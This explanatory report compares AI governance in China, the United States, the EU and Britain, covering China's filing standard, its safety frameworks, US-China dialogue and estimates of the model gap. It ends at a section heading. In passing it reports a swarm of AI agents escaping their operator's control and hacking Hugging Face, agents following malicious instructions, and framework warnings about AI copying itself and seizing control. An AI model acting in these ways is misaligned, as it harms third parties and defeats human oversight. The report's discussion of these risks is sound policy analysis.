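# AI governance in China and the West, and the China-UK dialogue on AI ethics and safety

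## The countries, institutions and ideas involved

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and informal pressures that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. China, the United States, the European Union and Britain each approach it differently. Much of their attention goes to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of these, so their governments matter most for AI. The two governments are also strategic rivals, which affects how they and their partners regulate, test and discuss the technology.

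The West has no single system of AI governance, though writers often contrast it with China as if it did. The EU has a general statute, the AI Act, which binds companies that offer AI in its market. The United States has no federal equivalent, and presidents steer AI largely by executive order. In June 2026, for instance, the Trump administration issued an order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, interprets them as placing the subject firmly within national security. Britain has no general AI law either and relies on its existing regulators and a government institute that tests models. A claim about "the West" may therefore be true only of the EU or only of the United States. The EU is arguably closer to China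 than to the United States in its willingness to bind AI companies by detailed rules.

### The main bodies

- The State Council is China's cabinet, which approves national plans and issues regulations.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator that leads on online content, algorithms and generative AI.
- China's Ministry of Science and Technology sets research policy and has overseen much of the official work on AI ethics.
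- China's Foreign Ministry represents the country in talks with other governments about AI.
- The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- The White House sets American AI policy and directs the federal agencies that carry it out.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models for the American government.
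- Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI policy at home.
- Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, or Foreign Office, leads on AI talks abroad.
- The AI Security Institute (AISI), inside the science department, tests advanced models; until February 2025 its name was the AI Safety Institute.

The CAC has no close Western counterpart. The China Media Project (2025) reports that it is directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. This helps explain why Chinese AI rules focus so much on the content chatbots produce, and why the Chinese idea of "safety" is wider than the English one.

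### Ethics, safety, security and *anquan*

AI ethics concerns principles such as fairness and accountability for a system's decisions. AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. Loss of control means that a system acts in ways its operators cannot direct or stop. AI security is protection against adversaries, such as thieves who try to steal a company's models and attackers who use AI against hospitals and power grids.

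The boundaries between categories such as safety and security are loose, and a single event can belong to both. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. This was a safety failure because OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and also a security failure because they had broken into Hugging Face. Xiao says that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the damage.

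Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and translators do not always render it the same way. In September 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, published a framework for managing AI risks. The English version is titled *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, but its first principle calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". The Chinese text uses *anquan* in both places. TC260's requirements for generative AI services have "security" in their official English title, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used "safety" in the title of its translation.

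The word's breadth causes more trouble than its translation. CSET counts more than 30 specific risks in that second document, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Regulators in Brussels or London would recognise all three, though they might class bias as an ethics issue. The document also has guidelines on how a chatbot should answer questions about Chinese history and China's political system, which few people in London would call safety. Combining these subjects is not new. A Chinese think tank's white paper on AI *anquan*, which appeared in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), opens with security issues and ethical implications together.

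The China Media Project concludes that key parts of the state's view of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This seems right about political content, but *anquan* covers more than censorship. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, TC260 went further into catastrophic risks, the risks of open-source models and the effects of AI on jobs when it revised its framework in 2025. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may be concerned about a model that helps someone make a weapon, one that gives a politically unacceptable answer about the Party, or both. The risks listed in a document are a better guide to which meaning is intended than its title.

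Which part of *anquan* is under discussion also matters for diplomacy. In an interview with ISDP (2026), a Swedish policy institute, the analyst Tom Abram discussed technical safety and the labelling of AI-generated content as areas where the EU and China might converge. The interview points to much deeper differences over the authority of the state.

### How close Chinese and American models are

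By the best late-2026 measure, China's leading model is about three months behind America's. The measure comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each leading one, Raschka calculated how long ago a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the field with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

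The lag depends heavily on when it is measured. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October; counted from that date, the lag at launch was 52 days. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The gap between American and Chinese companies' internal models could therefore be quite different, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

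Other estimates vary more than one might hope:

| Who measured | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | Chinese models against the American frontier, from 2023 to late 2025 | Seven months behind on average; four at the least, 14 at the most |
| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 | About eight months behind |
| China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) | Top Chinese and American models, in October 2026 | About 3 percent apart in performance |

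CAISI belongs to the US government and *China Daily* to the Chinese government, so both sources call for some caution. But the results conflict less than they appear to. CAISI tested only one model, months before Kimi K3.1 Pro existed, and a 3 percent difference in test scores can represent several months of work because the leading models score close together near the top of many tests. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind. Epoch AI's figures rule out a gap anywhere near five years at any time since 2023, so the gap has narrowed recently, but by less than DW reports.

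General scores can also hide specific weaknesses. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the hacking abilities of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the most recent frontier models in preliminary tests. That gap may matter most to a government worried about cyberattacks.

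How Chinese companies came so close is disputed. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lim and Kok report that Beijing called the charge groundless. If the accusation is largely correct, part of China's progress depends on access to American models, and the gap might widen again if that access ended.

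### Official and expert dialogue

Official dialogue, which diplomats call Track 1, takes place between governments. Expert dialogue, or Track 2, takes place among scientists, scholars or former officials, and their agreements do not bind their governments.

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Sun (2026) recounts in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. They did not hold a second for more than two years, though experts from the two countries kept meeting, including in the International Dialogues on AI Safety series. President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume government talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had been established and that Washington had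 proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap": the people who know most about frontier risks work in companies, universities and specialist groups, while governments hold the power to act. Each kind of dialogue therefore lacks either expertise or authority. Xiao also thinks the obstacles to cooperation are more political than technical, because experts already discuss most of the technical questions. That is plausible, although experts can agree more easily than governments because they do not have to carry out what they agree on.

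Some people in China work close to the line between official and unofficial dialogue. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Its prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, according to a Carnegie Endowment study of the association (2025). A meeting with either is not official, but what they hear may well reach officials. It is hard to tell from outside how much this affects policy.

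ChinUK, the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, is part of the expert side of the dialogue, though a British diplomat attended its opening in Beijing in 2019.

### Why Britain is of interest

Britain is a much smaller power in AI than the United States or China, but it is unusual in having both one of the leading government institutes for testing advanced models and a close alliance with the United States. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model together before that date. Nobody needs Beijing's consent to test a model that is on public sale, so Britain can learn a fair amount about Chinese AI without diplomacy.

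Britain also has its own channel to Beijing. Officials from the two countries met there on 20 May 2025 for a China-UK Dialogue on AI. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the head of the ministry's arms control department and a director from Britain's Foreign Office co-chaired the meeting, and the CAC and Britain's science department sent representatives. Higher-level meetings followed in 2026. Prime Minister Keir Starmer met Premier Li Qiang in Beijing in January, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026), and the two foreign ministers held a regular round of talks in June, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026).

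Britain's security concerns strain this channel. In November 2026 Mao Ning, a Chinese spokesperson, responded to reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected China to use AI frequently in hacking by 2028. Mao said such claims would damage Britain's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) reports that about a month later Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave a speech in Doha calling for cooperation with Beijing on AI crisis hotlines, but announced no agreement.

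### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: The State Council publishes a national plan for AI.
- June 2019: A Chinese government expert committee issues principles for responsible AI.
- November 2019: ChinUK opens in Beijing.
- August 2023: China's interim rules on generative AI take effect.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and China signs the declaration.
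- May 2024: The United States and China hold official talks on AI in Geneva.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: TC260 publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- December 2024: Chinese AI companies sign a set of safety commitments.
- February 2025: Chinese institutions launch CnAISDA, and Britain renames its AI Safety Institute.
- May 2025: British and Chinese officials hold a dialogue on AI in Beijing.
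- September 2025: TC260 publishes version 2.0 of its framework.
- January 2026: Starmer meets Li Qiang in Beijing.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree to open a government dialogue on AI.
- June 2026: The British and Chinese foreign ministers hold their strategic dialogue in Beijing.
- July 2026: The British and American institutes jointly test Kimi K3.
- 20 September 2026: Bessent meets Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announces the US-China AI dialogue.
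- Late September 2026: Trump and Xi agree at a summit to launch a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", by the American account in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).
- 4 November 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- December 2026: The head of MI6 calls for AI crisis hotlines with Beijing.

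## How China makes and enforces AI rules

### What the plans aim for

China's national plans for AI are first of all plans for growth. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017, called for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a minimum size for the core AI industry at each date, rising from 150 billion yuan to 400 billion and then 1 trillion. The plan also called for a first set of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms by 2025.

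The industry grew much faster than the plan required. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion US dollars) in 2025, three times the target for that year and already above the 2030 target. The comparison is rough because officials may count more businesses as "core AI" now than they did in 2017. Lawmaking has been slower, and China still has no general AI law.

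AI Plus, a State Council policy of August 2025, moved the emphasis from the size of the industry to how widely people use its products. It calls for applications such as smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The policy does not define the rate, which makes the targets harder to check.

The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues AI Plus and depends on a very large expansion of computing. In July 2026 Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, cited an estimate that the national computing network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment over the five years. This is a forecast rather than a target, and Jiang warned against a disorderly rush to build, as the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI Law* (2026) reported. China's AI computing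 capacity was already 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier.

None of these numbers measures safety. At the same briefing, Jiang compared AI to a legendary horse that should run both fast and steadily. He listed innovation as the NDRC's first priority and applications as its second. The third covered the balance between development and safety, support for new companies, and the planned AI law, according to TMTPost's *NDRC to Speed Up AI Law* (2026).

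The 2017 plan treats social stability as a reason both to use AI and to limit it. It says AI can help the state foresee threats to public security, and calls AI's role in maintaining stability irreplaceable. The plans say little about controlling information, but this aim dominates the rules of the CAC, which is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs. Growth probably ranks first and information control last in the plans, but the CAC's early rules may well reverse that order.

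### How an idea becomes a rule

The standard account of Chinese rule-making on AI is *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) by Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. It describes a funnel with four layers. Events in the world raise a problem, and Party ideology affects how officials see it. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies then argue over what to do, and the ministries and Party bodies write the rule. Ideas do not always pass through the layers in this order, and some skip a layer.

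China's rule on recommendation algorithms began with concern about control of the news. In 2017 the app Toutiao was choosing stories for its many readers by algorithm, which weakened the Party's hold on what people read, and the Party's main newspaper attacked the practice in a series of editorials. In 2020 a Chinese magazine raised another concern when it investigated how delivery apps pushed their drivers to ride dangerously fast. The final rule therefore covers both "mainstream values" in the news and drivers' working conditions, a combination that is hard to guess from ideology alone.

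Rules on deepfakes developed in a similar way. According to a later Carnegie Endowment study, face-swap videos caught the public's attention, and concern about them spread through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020. Regulators made stopgap rules for particular applications while asking policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government to explore broader ones. Companies also influenced the debate. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for the technology, and regulators adopted it.

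The CAC can move quickly once it takes up a subject. It publishes a draft, invites comments, negotiates with other ministries and issues a final "measure" or "provision", with no vote in the legislature. The draft rules on generative AI came out in April 2023 and the final version in July. Comments can change the rules substantially. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but under the final version they must take effective steps to improve its quality. The final version also exempts research and services not offered to the public in China.

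Companies and scholars have even more influence on technical standards, because they help write them. About 40 organisations drafted the current national standard on the safety of generative AI services. They include DeepSeek, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, Tsinghua University, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which helped to found ChinUK.

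### The binding rules, from 2022 to 2026

In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety, sorts the country's AI policy into layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Most of the binding regulations are rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), each covering one kind of service.

The first took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use personal data to charge customers unfairly different prices. The rule also introduced filing, which requires a company whose algorithm could shape public opinion or mobilise people to register it with the CAC and explain how it works. Later rules reuse this requirement.

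The deep synthesis rules followed in January 2023. Providers must label synthetic media that could mislead the public, and must tell users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice. The interim measures on generative AI took effect that August. They make providers responsible for what their models produce, and require a safety assessment and a filing before a service that can influence public opinion is offered to the public.

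Since September 2025, companies have also had to put two labels on AI-generated content: one that users can see or hear, and one in the file's metadata that software can read. Platforms must check for the metadata label and warn users about content that seems to be synthetic.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, put AI into a national cybersecurity statute for the first time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the new AI clause signals continued attention to development and safety but creates no new legal requirements.

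The most substantial addition to China's AI rules in 2026 covers AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The CAC and four other agencies issued the rules on 10 April, with effect from 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14 and separate modes for different ages. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final text softened several other requirements in the draft.

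The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reads the draft of these rules as a significant expansion of Chinese governance, from content controls to a broader range of social harms. This seems right, since dependence on a chatbot is a problem regardless of the chatbot's political content, and legislators in many countries worry about it. But growth is still among the CAC's priorities. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists the "healthy development" of the services first among the companion rules' stated aims, before national security and the rights of individuals.

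In July, new measures on AI ethics and AI agents arrived alongside the companion rules. Sarah Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, sees the three together as a shift from broad principles to detailed rules based on risk. In August the legislature reviewed a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). By late October China also had new export controls on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that these were "not the end of open weight", despite fears abroad that they would stop Chinese companies from publishing their models' weights.

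### The missing AI law

China's State Council put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, then left it off in 2025. In March 2026, the head of the legislature promised to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In May, the State Council undertook to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

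On 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, again promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reports that China had no unified national AI statute at that point. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, but gave no date for any of these measures.

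Chinese scholars have drafted their own model AI laws. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law produced early versions, Nanjing University scholars wrote a third, and Zhejiang University published another proposal in October 2026. None has legal force, but according to Sheehan, such drafts are one way ideas reach the people who write the rules.

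The CAC loses little influence from the delay. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator keeps its influence through the standards committee TC260, which can update a framework every year. The NDRC, an agency responsible for growth, now speaks publicly for the new law, which may matter more. If it also leads the drafting, the law would probably be lighter than one the CAC might write alone.

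### How a chatbot gets through filing

Under the measures on generative AI, a company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public must assess the chatbot's safety. The numbers it has to meet are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and in force since 1 November 2025. The standard developed from a TC260 technical document of February 2024, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English.

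The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not mandatory. In practice, though, it seems closer to an entry requirement than to advice, because its introduction says it supports filing, so a company that ignored it would have to persuade the CAC some other way.

The company starts with its training data, taking a random sample from each website or dataset before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It repeats the check after collection, then filters all the data and tests what remains. It must combine any foreign data reasonably with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

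An appendix lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others are commercial wrongs such as theft of trade secrets, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and poor answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The company must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding such content and update it weekly.

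Next, the company builds three banks of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions that might draw a risky answer, and covers all 31 types. The second has at least 500 questions the chatbot should refuse. The third has at least 500 it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs". The company updates all three at least once a month.

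| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data of each kind | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90 percent acceptable |
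| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5 percent refused |

Under the last row, a chatbot would fail if it refused every question about Chinese politics, even though that is the easiest way to avoid a politically unacceptable answer. The regulator wants chatbots to give approved answers. Developers therefore need more than a list of forbidden words, because the model has to learn the approved position as well as the dangerous subjects.

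A chatbot can meet the 90 percent rate even if it gets every question of one type wrong, because the rate pools all 31 types. A type in the first two groups can have as few as 50 of the 2,000 questions, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. Getting all 25 wrong would lower the score by only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test partly addresses this, but only for political and discriminatory content.

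The company then sends its results, keywords, test questions and data-labelling rules to the provincial office of the CAC. That office reviews them and passes the application to the national regulator. Officials may also test the chatbot themselves. A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model can use a simpler registration process. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed filing with the national CAC.

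After launch, the company must employ monitors, repeat its safety assessment after important updates, and suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. It must also let users stop it from training on their conversations, and the standard suggests that this option be no more than four clicks away.

Outside this process, the CAC relies on campaigns. In June 2025 it said that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. It is much less clear how strictly anyone enforces the standard itself. In a note on its translation, CSET doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable, given "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

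### How frontier risks entered policy

The standard's 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An item on national security might cover some of these risks, but a company can complete every test in the standard without learning whether its model poses any of them.

Such dangers entered Chinese policy through guidance instead. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) included a passage on future systems that might acquire resources by themselves, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, kept the same structure but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

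The frameworks identify dangers better than they explain how to address them. Version 2.0 warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", and proposed strengthening the assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source models. The Carnegie Endowment found this remedy unsatisfying but considered the acknowledgment of the risk significant. TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026, shortly before Xi met Trump. That month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

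Not all Chinese institutions treat these risks as urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Its greater concern with hacking is understandable, since that danger already exists.

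AI agents have quickly become a higher priority for Chinese authorities. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread widely in China in early 2026, and several agencies issued warnings about it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* links OpenClaw to a surge of official attention and reports that TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety. A 90-page report from a standards body later listed 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards.

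### What remains voluntary

Nearly all of China's measures on frontier risks are voluntary for companies. One example is the testing programme of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Companies could register for its 2026 assessments, which took place in June and July and led to certificates and published results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Because the programme is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

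The safety commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 have the same weakness. Companies renewed them at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was absent from the second round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed a separate set of international commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them. Compliance was patchy in other countries too.

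China has no single counterpart to Britain's AISI. CnAISDA presents itself as one, but it is a network of existing institutions. Its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, puts safety first, while its Chinese name, as given by the Carnegie Endowment, puts development first and means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

Other organisations do the testing. CAICT has its benchmark, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published a strategy for frontier risks and its own evaluation results. Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors leading models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

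The organisations able to test a frontier model cannot stop its release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the gap Xiao describes between expertise and authority also exists within the Chinese state, and finds a similar problem in Washington.

### Whether the principles survive the incentives

Analysts at MERICS, a German institute for research on China, argue that China's safety principles conflict with the incentives of the state. They have good grounds, since officials have targets for adoption and none for safety, and the state is counting on AI for growth. A provincial official who slowed a leading local company over a speculative risk would give up measurable progress on adoption or growth for a safety benefit that no one measures.

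The criticism also applies to what counts as safety. CNAS (2026), an American think tank focused on national security, writes that Chinese models become more ideologically aligned with the Party with every release. It also reports that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. CNAS treats the ideological alignment as a threat, but a Chinese regulator might call it compliance, because the filing tests reward it. Those tests do not check whether agents follow malicious instructions.

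Other analysts think Chinese safety policy is more substantial than this suggests. They can point to yearly revisions of the framework, a dedicated working group and the companion rules, which took some young customers away from a popular industry. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* found that Chinese officials and scholars also follow foreign work closely. Some companies have gone further than any rule requires. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI described a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi and a staged release of the model GLM-5.3.

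Each view seems right about different risks. On content, labelling and the protection of children, China has binding duties, a regulator that wants to enforce them and companies that have changed their products. On frontier risks it has published serious documents but compels companies to do very little, so the MERICS criticism is hard to answer. This could change fairly easily, without waiting for the AI law. Filing already obliges companies to build question banks and meet pass rates, so TC260 could add a bank on cyberattacks or biological weapons by revising a standard. Loss of control would be harder to test, because it depends on what a model does over a long task and not only on how it answers a question. If TC260 revises the standard again without adding any test of these risks, it will be more reasonable to conclude that the incentives are prevailing.

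### What China asks for abroad

In its AI diplomacy, China mainly seeks a central role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries to build and use the technology. Xi set out this approach in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. These positions suit many of the poorer countries. They also suit China, because it has more support in the General Assembly than in groups of rich democracies, and because countries that lack AI are future customers for Chinese models.

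The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference released in July 2025, contains more about safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the plan's safety proposals as detailed but their implementation as unclear. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, later suggested a UN-centred system for frontier risks, with cross-border evaluations, early warning and emergency response.

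At the same conference in 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with few details and no timetable. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows a Brazilian minister among the founders' representatives at the ceremony. Apart from China, none of the founding countries is home to a leading frontier developer.

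WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai and is independent of the UN, though its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its independence is slightly at odds with China's insistence on the UN as the main channel, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's initiative.

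WAICO's role in AI safety is uncertain. Its agreement promises AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", terms general enough for almost any government to accept. Geopolitechs expects WAICO to replace CnAISDA as China's main channel for AI safety governance abroad, while the CAC keeps to its domestic rules. If so, foreign safety institutes would be dealing with an organization that has many members and a broad political purpose, which might make it a worse partner for technical work than a small group of laboratories.

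China's legislature ratified the World AI Cooperation Agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it, and that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was still preparing to become fully operational. China says it will focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in the Global South.

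## How the United States, the European Union and Britain govern AI

China requires companies to file even an ordinary chatbot with a regulator before the public can use it, and no Western government does. Otherwise the American, EU and British systems have little in common. They differ in what triggers a duty, who checks that a company has met it, and what the penalty is.

### American policy since the Action Plan

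The Trump administration set out its approach in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, whose three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, so it does not legally bind companies. Parts of it had bipartisan support. The House Science Committee (2026) notes that many of its proposals, such as more computing power for researchers and better evaluation of AI, match those of an earlier House report that the Democrat Ted Lieu helped to lead.

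Three executive orders accompanied the plan, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. One speeds up data centre construction, and another promotes exports of American AI. The third tells federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. This third order is the closest federal policy comes to China's rules on what chatbots say, but it is much narrower because a company whose chatbot fails the test loses government contracts but can still sell to everyone else.

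By mid-2026 the administration also wanted to see the most capable models before their public release. On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists mixed aims for the order, including less regulation and better protection of government and private computer systems. PPC Land (2026) reports that it provides for a 30-day government review of frontier models, and likens this to the safety review Trump had abolished 17 months before. A draft had allowed 90 days, but industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, objected.

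An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so a review of this kind depends on the companies' cooperation unless an existing statute lets the government demand a model. In June the companies seemed willing to cooperate. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. Anthropic was already offering its Mythos model only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies.

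### The fight over state laws

The binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

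The White House has tried to stop state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Action Plan, published that month, proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit to override.

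The case for a single national rule is reasonable, because models cross state borders and a small company may struggle to follow many different laws. It would be much stronger if the administration were offering a federal law with comparable duties to replace the state laws. Blocking them without a replacement would leave the largest developers with only their voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk.

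### The White House Accord and its auditors

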